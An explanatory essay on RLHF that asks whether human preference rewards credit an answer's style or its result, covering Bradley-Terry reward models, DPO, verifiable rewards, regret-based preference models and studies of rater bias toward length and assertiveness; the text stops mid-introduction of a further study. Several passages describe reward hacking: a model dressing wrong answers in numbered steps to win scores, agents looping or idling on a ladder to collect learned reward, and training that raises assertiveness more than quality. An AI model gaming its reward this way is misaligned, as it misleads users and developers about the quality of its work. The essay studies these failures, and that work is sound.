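# Human preference judgments as rewards: do they reward the method and style of an answer or its result?

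## Preference rewards, verifiable rewards and the meaning of "how"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their responses. Before RLHF, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to imitate example answers written by people. It can then follow instructions but may still produce unhelpful or misleading responses, so developers add a stage in which some responses receive higher rewards than others and training makes those responses more likely. When a program can check the answer, it can also assign the reward. For much of what people ask a chatbot, nobody can write such a program, so the reward comes from people who compare or score responses. These raters may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users.

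Raters judge what they can see, including the reasoning shown, the tone, the layout and the answer itself. This raises the question of whether training on their choices rewards a model for how it does a task or for the result it gets. A small example of how these rewards work makes the question easier to discuss.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a word problem asks how many 48-seat buses a school needs to take 137 pupils and 8 teachers on a trip. Response A opens with a friendly line, then gives numbered steps that add 137 and 8 to get 145, divide 145 by 48 to get about 3.02, and round that to 3. It ends with the answer, 3 buses, in bold. Response B gives the correct answer, 4, in a single line, with the explanation that 145 people need seats and three buses hold only 144.

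In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads the prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes forms that ask for a degree of preference on a five- or eight-point scale, though training typically uses only which response was preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that developers ask for comparisons because qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct version to copy, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one. Both may be right or both wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from the pair.

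Suppose that 100 raters look at A and B, and 69 of them pick A. (The rounding in A is the sort of step a reader nods through.) The developers now need to turn choices into a number. They train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single score, r, to any response to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

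P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance is 69% if A scores 0.8 higher and 88% if A scores 2 higher. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For this pair alone, that gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(69/31), or about 0.8. A real reward model has one set of parameters for many thousands of pairs, so it has to learn which features of the text are associated with winning across all of them.

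Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves every predicted choice the same. No point on the scale therefore means "correct". The basic formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying r. Liu and colleagues object that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. In the bus example, the formula gives equal weight to the rater who multiplies 48 by 3 and the rater who skims, and treats their differences as noise around a single score. The formula also doesn't specify what r measures. It could be the total reward collected along the way (partial return) or the shortfall from the best that could have been done (regret). Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) defend the regret reading in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*.

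### Training against the score, or straight on the pairs

With a reward model in hand, developers let the language model write responses to many prompts, score each response, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This is the reinforcement-learning step. The quantity it maximizes has two parts:

expected r(response) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, so without this penalty the language model may drift toward exploiting its weaknesses instead of improving. Raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure is called gaming or, mostly in the technical literature, "reward hacking".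 If numbered steps and bold type raise the score, for instance, a model can add them to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

A smaller β makes the trained model favor the higher-reward answer more strongly. In the exact solution to the trade-off, the trained model gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With β at 1, the ideal trained model writes A about 2.2 times as often as B, which matches the raters' own odds of 69 to 31. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^8, or nearly 3,000 to one. The raters' majority of about two to one has become near certainty in the model, even though A leaves a person without a seat. Training in practice only approximates this optimum, but it moves the model toward it.

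Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to get rid of the separate reward model. They turned the equation around, so that it expresses the reward of a response through the trained model's own probabilities: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the starting one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt that extra term cancels. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and for a rater who chose A the quantity to minimize is

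−log logistic( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

where π is the model in training and π₀ the model at the start. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, and the push is stronger when the model's implied ranking disagrees with the rater's. The appeal is largely practical. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an openly released family of language models, compared the two routes without much tuning of either. Average results were similar, slightly better for direct training, which took about 4 hours on one machine node where reinforcement learning took roughly 28 hours on two.

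Either way, the model receives a preference reward, a training reward that comes from raters' choices. Direct training removes a component, but it still assumes that one hidden score explains the choices, and it doesn't correct the raters' mistake about the buses.

### A program in place of the rater

A verifiable reward is a training reward that a model receives only when a program confirms the result. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3*, which acknowledges similar earlier work. The method keeps the objective above, including the KL term, but replaces the reward model with a checking function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The team chose the value of 10 based on pilot runs. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the team prompted the model to write out its steps. A program then extracted the final number and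 compared it with the stored answer.

Under this rule, Response A to the bus problem gets no reward because it ends in 3, even though its addition and division are correct. Response B gets 10 because it ends in 4. The 69 raters' judgments don't affect either reward. A page of nonsense that ended in 4 would also get 10.

The check can also mark a right answer wrong. If B had given its answer before its reason, the last number on the line would have been 144, and a program that takes the last number would have rejected the answer. Developers therefore often reward the expected layout too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a rule-based reward that adds a term for format to a term for correctness. *Tulu 3* went further. Exactly half of its 29,946 verifiable prompts posed no mathematics problem and instead set explicit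 constraints on the response, which a program checked. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can evidently reward the manner of a response as strictly as any rater, if someone can write that manner down as a rule.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the reasons developers like such checks: a program gives the same answer the same score every time, it takes almost no compute, and a developer can work out in advance what it pushes the model toward. A learned reward model is an approximation, and training tends to exploit its errors. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise describes the switch to a verification function as an attempt to prevent gaming, though a faulty check can be gamed too. The supply of checkable tasks is also limited. Mathematical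 proofs and answers with many equivalent forms are already hard for a simple rule to check, and open-ended helpfulness mostly offers a program nothing to compare.

### Three questions inside one word

An old maxim in reinforcement learning is that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, designers should reward a chess program for winning rather than for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game.

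In the bus problem, the program rewarded the correct number of buses, while the hypothetical raters rewarded a wrong number that was presented well. The maxim therefore seems to count against raters, but its "how" combines three questions: whether the reward attaches to the finished response or its steps, whether the rater can see the text or its effect in the world, and which features of the response influence the rater's choice.

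Ordinary preference training attaches its reward to the whole response, which is less unusual than the maxim makes it sound. Lambert explains that a standard reward model gives one score at the end of the response, whereas a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe the usual mathematical setup similarly, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action that receives a single reward. Response A gets no separate reward for adding 137 and 8. In form, then, a preference reward is a reward on a result, just as the answer check is, so the dispute has to be about the other two questions.

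However, the result being rated is a text that usually includes the model's visible reasoning, the steps or explanation it writes before the answer or as part of it. A rater who likes the steps in A rewards the written steps, which may not reflect how the model arrived at 3. The degree to which visible reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer is called faithfulness. A model could reach a number some other way and write a tidy derivation for it. Raters cannot tell this from the text alone, and a program that reads only the final number does not check the derivation at all.

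In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) object that an expert who approves a health plan or a proposed experiment judges it before it has been carried out. They call this prejudgment and contrast it with "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. People can supply grounded rewards too. 
Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty does so, while an expert who marks the recipe does not. For the bus problem, a grounded reward would come from the teacher who counts heads on the morning of the trip.

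Checking answers against a key meets this standard less well than its reputation suggests. The 4 in the answer key came from a person who did the sum, not from observing the world, and Silver and Sutton class training to match experts' answers as learning from human data. Running a program that the model has written and observing what happens is nearer to what they want. Their main objection to prejudgment is that it usually limits performance, because a model cannot discover strategies that raters fail to appreciate. They argue for this claim but do not measure it. Any such limit depends on how much raters can recognize, and since comparing answers is easier than composing them, raters may well reward a strategy they could never have devised.

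A single comparison shows very little about which features of a response led to the choice. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a user asks about the president of South Africa. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the second response, which had the right name but was also fuller and more careful in tone. The recorded choice is the same whichever of these features decided it. A reward model can only separate them if it also sees pairs, such as the bus problem, in which the correct answer is curt and the wrong one is polished.

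People who collect preference data know some of the ways raters favor style, meaning features such as length, layout, tone and expressed confidence that can change while the claims stay the same. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, formatting habits, undue weight on how a response begins, and a preference for responses that agree with the user. Length and formatting are the easier ones to detect and correct in training. Agreement with the user is harder, partly because it reflects a tendency in the raters that their instructions don't mention.

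Not every such influence is an error, though. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert contrasts asking which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. The question about the president has a right answer that a rater can miss. But rhythm and tone are a large part of what the user wanted from the poem, so a rater who chooses by them is judging the result.

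## Do people compare results or decisions? A grid-world experiment

The Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in r into choices, whatever r measures. It is hard to tell what r measures from a single answer to a single question, because the result and the decision to give it are the same text. The two can be told apart when raters watch something act over several steps, since a careless route can pick up more points along the way than a sensible one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied the difference with a small driving game.

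### The delivery van

In the game, a yellow van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. It loses 1 point for each move on white road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin in a cell adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Coins never disappear, but a coin at best cancels the point lost by moving, so the van can't gain points by returning to the same coin.

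The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They explained the rules in dollars, let each person drive the van for a while, and then showed 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, typically three moves long. For each pair, the person chose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell". Of the 143 participants, the researchers dropped 58 over their answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 who had ever preferred running into a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. These exclusions removed almost two-thirds of the participants, so the results describe raters who had understood the game.

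### The two formulas

Most earlier work assumed that people compare partial return, the total reward collected within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic( Σr(clip 1) − Σr(clip 2) )

Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Defining that takes two more quantities. The value of a position, V\*, is the total reward that a perfect player could expect from there onward. Q\* is the total to expect from taking a particular action first and playing perfectly afterwards. The difference between them is the optimal advantage of the action:

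A\*(position, action) = Q\*(position, action) − V\*(position)

The best action in any position has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, which gives

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic( ΣA\*(clip 1) − ΣA\*(clip 2) )

Knox and colleagues use a simpler grid to show how the formulas differ. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the only aim is to reach a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first formula predicts an even split.

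Now suppose that both clips begin five steps from the goal, where the value is −5. In one, the van moves two steps toward the goal and has three left, for a total of five steps and a regret of 0. In the other, it moves two steps away and has seven left, for a total of nine steps and a regret of 4. Each wrong step has an advantage of −2 because it wastes a move and requires another to undo it. The regret formula gives the clip that heads for the goal a probability of logistic(4), or about 98%, of being preferred.

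Regret measures how well the van drives, but it is defined entirely by expected results, so style doesn't affect it. Two equally short routes have the same regret, however different they look on the screen.

### Which formula fitted

Knox and colleagues scored each formula by its cross-entropy loss on choices they had not used for fitting. The loss is lower when a formula gives more probability to what people chose. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, partial return gives 0.62, and regret gives 0.57.

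Those losses correspond to a typical probability of about 54% for the recorded choices under partial return and 56% under regret. Regret's lead is modest, and neither formula comes close to predicting individual choices. This is partly because neither formula can have a loss below 0.69 on a "same" answer, and because the researchers deliberately picked many pairs on which the two formulas disagree.

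A more direct check looked only at pairs with the same difference in points. Within these pairs, people tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. If people had only added up points, the van's position should not have affected their choices.

The most informative result, to my mind the one that should temper talk of a winner, would be easy to miss in an appendix.

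Knox and colleagues fitted a looser formula with separate weights for the value of the starting position, the points collected and the value of the final position. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. People gave the value of the van's final position nearly the full weight that regret requires, but gave only about half to what the van could have achieved from its starting position. Their judgments were therefore closer to regret, which evaluates decisions, than to partial return, which adds up points, but matched neither exactly.

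The choice of formula also affected what a van learned. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 human choices, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With a few hundred choices or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. But partial return needed a second batch of data to do so, which the researchers collected specifically to improve its results. With the first batch alone, it produced driving worse than random moves.

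### What the fitted function contains

If people judge decisions, developers who assume partial return are fitting the wrong formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what they learn as a result. The partial-return and regret formulas both add up one number per step and compare the totals. Fitting finds the numbers that best explain people's choices, so if those choices came from regret, the numbers approximate the optimal advantage. The developers then use these numbers as a reward.

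When the advantage function is exact, rewarding the van for the quality of each move leaves the same policies optimal as under the original reward, even though it seems to breach the maxim about rewarding what to achieve and not how. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each position. The best action always earns 0 and every other action earns less, so a route totals 0 if it consists entirely of best actions and less than 0 otherwise. Later moves can't make up for a bad one, because no move earns more than 0.

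Using the advantage function as the reward can even make learning easier. When a van earns 50 points only at the destination, the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier moves helped it get there, whereas the advantage gives each move a score immediately. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage function than with the true reward.

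The argument depends on the best action earning exactly 0. Choices between clips of equal length cannot guarantee that, because a constant added to every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount. In the simple grid, a step toward the goal should earn 0 and a step away −2. Adding 1.5 to each makes them 1.5 and −0.5. A van that shuttles back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip, so it can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. A constant that is too low biases the policy toward ending the episode, which is harmful in tasks where it is best to keep going.

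In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward to accumulate with using it only to choose the best immediate action. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward correctly predicted which method would do better. The grids were small and the simulated raters followed the regret formula, so the low failure rate may not carry over to people. Including steps after the end of an episode, all worth 0, in the training clips could reduce the problem. Choosing the highest-scoring immediate action avoids the problem of the constant, since adding the same constant to every action's score does not change their ranking.

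A less fortunate mistake is to learn the value of positions instead of the advantage of actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that this can happen when people take future results into account in comparing single moves and the learned reward depends only on the position reached. The agent is then rewarded for being in a promising position. The paper cites an agent that earlier researchers trained on the arcade game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for being close to success. An exact advantage function would not give positive reward for waiting, since its value is never above 0.

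Marklund and colleagues also construct a three-position example in which mixing even a little value into the reward produces the worst possible policy. The example depends on a rewarding goal that the agent can rarely reach and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely. The theorem covers only this example, though the ladder has much the same structure.

### Complete responses and longer conversations

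For a clip in which chance plays no part, the values of the intermediate positions cancel and regret reduces to

regret = V\*(start) − [ Σr + V\*(end) ]

If two clips start from the same position, V\*(start) is the same for both and cancels out. If both end the episode, no further reward is available, so V\*(end) is 0. Only the difference in summed reward remains, and the regret formula becomes the partial-return formula. Knox and colleagues therefore conclude that the two models coincide when the clips have the same start, transitions are deterministic, and both clips end the episode. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the dispute in a similar way. Its simulated raters compare the summed rewards of full trajectories, because comparing shorter segments by the same rule gives choices that do not match human judgments.

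Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions, at least as ordinary preference training treats them. The prompt is the shared start, each response is a single action, and the episode ends when the response does. The better result is then also the better decision, so even many such comparisons could not show whether a rater was comparing results or decisions. In the bus problem, under either formula, a rater who cares about seats prefers the correct answer and one who likes numbered steps prefers the wrong one. Choosing between regret and partial return therefore cannot settle whether style influences r.

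However, the episode ends with the response only by convention, since the teacher still has to book the buses. If the reward comes on the morning of the trip, a rater who judges the answer beforehand has to estimate what will follow from it. The prejudgment that Silver and Sutton object to is then an estimated advantage. An exact estimate would leave the best policy unchanged, so their objection has to depend on errors in raters' estimates.

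In a conversation of several turns, the models can predict different preferences even if we consider only the chat itself. Suppose the teacher asks for a booking plan. One reply immediately gives a number of buses. The other asks whether any pupil uses a wheelchair, since that may take up extra seats. A rater who goes by immediate reward prefers the first reply because it is more useful right away. A rater who goes by regret also considers that the second may lead to a better plan one turn later. Regret also accounts for different starting points, such as when one user gives every detail at the outset and another makes a muddled request. Users' replies cannot be predicted exactly, so a sensible question may still lead to a bad conversation.

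Knox and colleagues apply this to the training of early conversational systems such as ChatGPT. Developers trained the model to maximize the score of each reply alone, as if the conversation ended there. If the score is an immediate reward, this training ignores everything that happens in later turns. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the later consequences, so choosing the best-scoring reply at each turn is correct. The code is the same in both cases, but the advantage interpretation holds only if raters considered later turns when they judged the replies.

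### Whether raters know the best move

The regret formula assumes that raters can tell good play from bad. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when raters have less expertise. They designed the van game so that bad moves were obvious but the best move was usually hard to find, and regret still fitted better than partial return. But the half weight on the starting position suggests that people only partly accounted for what had been possible. A rater who compares two legal arguments or two long programs may have a much vaguer idea of the best alternative, and may also see only part of what happened.

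Later models assume that the rater knows less. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model raters as judging a clip by the reward within it plus the reward they believe will follow, and that belief can be wrong. They show that if people choose this way, a learner can still recover their goals separately from their beliefs, although the standard fitting method mixes the two. *SP3O* (2026) likewise identifies the regret model's main assumption as being that raters know the advantage function, and proposes a model between regret and partial return that requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

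In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's preferences closer to one formula or the other in similar grid games. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question.

| Change to the task | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
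|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them in one game, test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, small | Not statistically significant |

Displaying the quantity is impossible in ordinary preference collection, because it requires the reward that developers are trying to learn. Training people is feasible, but those who had learned to calculate regret did not keep doing so in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the choices of people without special training already fit the regret formula better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit the partial return formula. This supports the idea that judging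 decisions comes fairly naturally, even if calculating regret does not. But the participants had all learned the game's reward beforehand, whereas chatbot raters bring their own standards.

The wording experiment replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Only the outcomes question produced a statistically significant shift.

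Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the question. To test cases involving chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They asked one group of 10 "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to focus them on where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly toward regret, the measure of decision quality, but did not move significantly toward the outcome-based measure that the question was meant to encourage.

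## What people reward when they rate responses: two studies of human ratings

The people in the van game had learned the points before they judged anything, but someone who rates a chatbot's answer has had no such lesson. They often can't tell whether the answer is right without doing the work they asked the chatbot to do, so they have to infer it from the text. Psychologists have a model of this kind of inference, which helps separate two reasons why a rater might reward style.

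### The lens model

Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the lens model to Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik, who studied perception in the late 1920s and early 1930s. In the model, a person judges something they can't see, the criterion, from things they can see, the cues. For example, a forecaster might use today's temperature (a cue) to predict tomorrow's (the criterion). A cue's validity is how closely it is related to the criterion, and its use is how much the person's judgment depends on it.

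Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the judgment as a weighted sum of the cues. A matching equation predicts the criterion from the same cues:

judgment = u₁ × cue₁ + u₂ × cue₂ + … + error

criterion = v₁ × cue₁ + v₂ × cue₂ + … + error

The weights u measure use and the weights v measure validity. People judge well when u and v agree and the errors are small.

In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists. Ten clinicians had estimated the IQ of 78 patients from inkblot tests, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) recounts that some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones.

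The 69 hypothetical raters who preferred the tidy wrong answer about the buses may have differed in a similar way. For a rater who simply enjoys numbered steps, style is a want. For one who cares only about the number of buses and takes the steps as a sign of sound arithmetic, style is evidence. Suppose that a rater scores a response as follows:

score = s × (numbered steps) + w × (believed chance that the answer is right)

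Suppose also that seeing numbered steps raises the believed chance by b. Adding steps then raises the score by s + w × b. For a rater who simply likes steps, b is 0, and for one who uses them only as evidence, s is 0. These two raters may make the same choices, and a reward model fitted to those choices would give the steps the same credit in either case.

Once somebody points out that three buses hold only 144 people, the rater who used the steps as evidence of a correct answer no longer has any reason to prefer Response A. The rater who likes steps for their own sake still has one, though the missing seat may outweigh it. In training, a developer who rewards a feature people want for itself, such as the rhythm of a poem, gives users something they value. If the feature is only evidence of a good answer, the reward works only while the two go together, and a model can learn to produce the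 feature without the good answer.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

To find out whether raters use a cue well, researchers need some measure of the quality being judged. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) got one for *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by checking responses for errors themselves.

One study used 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. The people giving overall scores may have cared little about accuracy, or they may not have checked it. The workers who marked errors were told to use Wikipedia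 or Google, but the other group was not.

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues put a hidden instruction before each request to change the tone of the response. The model was told either to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, or to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Another pair of instructions varied complexity, with one requesting short words suited to a child and the other technical language suited to an expert. Five models produced 1,500 responses. Separate groups of workers rated overall quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each response was. The judgments of assertiveness and complexity confirmed that the instructions had worked.

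An assertive response might really contain fewer errors, so the three researchers also checked 300 responses themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

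Crowd workers marked fewer responses as factually wrong than the researchers did, whatever the tone, but the gap was much wider for assertive responses. The workers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses and about a tenth of it for assertive ones. In this sample, the researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive responses as cautious ones. The workers marked fewer than a third as many assertive responses as cautious ones as wrong, so they treated assertiveness as a sign of fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

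The researchers found fewer errors in complex responses than in simple ones, but the crowd workers' error estimates were nearly the same for both.

The researchers' own rates are less precise than they look. If they divided their 300 responses evenly among the five versions, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight responses. They also acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive responses is much larger than a few disputed cases could explain.

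The workers were asked about facts and not about what they liked, but they did not necessarily use tone as evidence, because liking can affect judgments of fact. In the 900-response experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different request. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason for them to be less accurate than the others. The workers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a response, which then influences their answers to specific questions. A worker could therefore have overlooked errors simply because they enjoyed an assertive tone.

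Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), so Hosking and colleagues concluded that training on such scores could make models more assertive as a side effect. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere. At the same quality score, the Llama responses were more assertive. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the models differed in size and training data. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so the comparison is between two ways of using people's preferences and can't show what happens without them. Command's lower assertiveness at equal quality does suggest that a model can please raters while sounding less assertive.

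### Twelve features and seven priorities

Those models are now several generations old, and the experiment covered only two aspects of style. In a working paper, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined more aspects in a larger set of human ratings. They reanalyzed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants living in 35 countries rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

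Before using any chatbot, the participants moved sliders to show how important various qualities were to them. Each then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues chose seven text features, each designed to approximate one of the surveyed qualities without anyone having to judge it.

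| Quality in the survey | Mean importance (0–100) | Text feature meant to approximate it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Absence of cut-off endings, heavy repetition and invented dialogue |
| Safe | 80.5 | Phrases expressing caution |
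| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases that introduce other viewpoints |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary |
| Reflects the person's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the person's description of themselves |

They added five features that were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or opening disclaimers such as "as an AI".

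A simple correlation between length and rating would mislead, because some people give high marks to everything and some requests call for long answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared only answers to the same prompt from the same person, using the formula

rating = conversation baseline + Σ(weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The baseline accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation share, including the prompt and how generously the participant rates. The model effect accounts for differences between models, since one model may write longer answers and also be better liked for other reasons. The position effect accounts for the order of the answers on the screen. A feature's weight is the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, with everything else in the formula held constant.

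Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, followed by similarity to the prompt, at 3.69. Ratings were 2.14 points lower for answers with refusals and disclaimers and 1.93 points higher for answers with lists and headings, while phrases of caution made almost no difference. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven features based on the survey raised this to 22.6%, and adding instead the five features the survey did not ask about raised it to 23.1%. All twelve together raised it to 25.6%, which left most of the variation unexplained.

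Later in the conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still did better, by 1.84 points, so the preference for longer answers isn't only due to better models writing more.

A computer can count words exactly, but counting numbers and capitalized words is a very poor way to measure factuality, so this result doesn't show that people care more about length than about facts. A sentence that names the wrong president scores as well as one that names the right president. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between this count and how factual participants later said their chosen answers were. Of the twelve features, length was the most closely related to how factual an answer seemed, though the association was small.

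### Whether people reward what they say they want

On average, the importance people gave a quality in the survey had no detectable effect on how much they rewarded the matching text feature. One might conclude that people don't know what they want, or that they reward something other than what they say they want.

Chen and colleagues tried a measure closer to what a reader would notice. After each conversation, participants had rated how well their chosen answer performed on each quality, such as factuality or safety. The researchers used these ratings from half of the participants to build a profile of how each model came across. In the other half, who had never seen the profiles, people who put relatively more importance on a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that the first half had perceived as strong on it. The average effect on the study's scale was 0.85, compared with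 0.00 for the text features.

The match between priorities and profiles was specific, because the average effect fell to about zero when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality. The match weakened but remained when they removed each model's general reputation for quality. They needed this second check because a model that seemed good at one thing generally seemed good at the others, with a mean correlation between qualities of 0.92. They treat the comparison between profiles and text features as exploratory because it wasn't in their original analysis plan.

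So people seem to reward the qualities they say they care about, as far as they can perceive them. But participants judged how factual a model seemed, and nobody checked the facts. Long answers could have made a model seem factual to the first half of the participants and also led the second half to reward it.

In free-text comments, 24% of participants asked at least once, without prompting from the survey, for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic coding caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who tended to ask for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This is the best sign in the data that some people had a preference about length and rated accordingly. Participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities didn't predict how much weight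 they gave to length.

### What the ratings leave open

Hosking and colleagues could study both halves of the lens model because they had checked the facts. PRISM doesn't record which answers were correct, so it is what Dhami and Mumpower call a single-system design. Researchers can use it to estimate how much people rely on each cue, such as length, but not whether relying on that cue makes their ratings more accurate. In 61% of the conversations, participants discussed their values or a controversial topic, so there was often no correct answer to record.

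The 5.56-point weight for length corresponds to s + w × b in the formula for the bus raters. If a correct answer is worth 50 points to someone and extra length makes them 11 percentage points more confident that an answer is correct, they could be rewarding length only as evidence of correctness. If length doesn't change their confidence at all, they reward it only because they want longer answers. Many other combinations give the same total.

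Longer answers may also have contained more of what people asked for. The median response in PRISM was only 57 words, and a cap on length cut off about 13% of responses mid-sentence. An extra sentence in a 57-word answer can easily be the one the user needed. Chen and colleagues had no measure of correctness or substance to put in their formula, so the effect they attribute to length includes any real improvement that came with it.

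People's stated reasons don't settle the question either. Participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice, and these ratings closely matched how well they thought the chosen answer had performed, but were much less closely related to measured features such as length. However, participants gave both sets of ratings together, after the conversation, and only for the answer they had chosen. Someone who picked an answer because it looked thorough might sincerely report that it was factual.

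### Longer explanations for the same answer

If people treat length as evidence that an answer is right, then lengthening an answer should make them more confident in it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study online (UC Irvine, January 2025).

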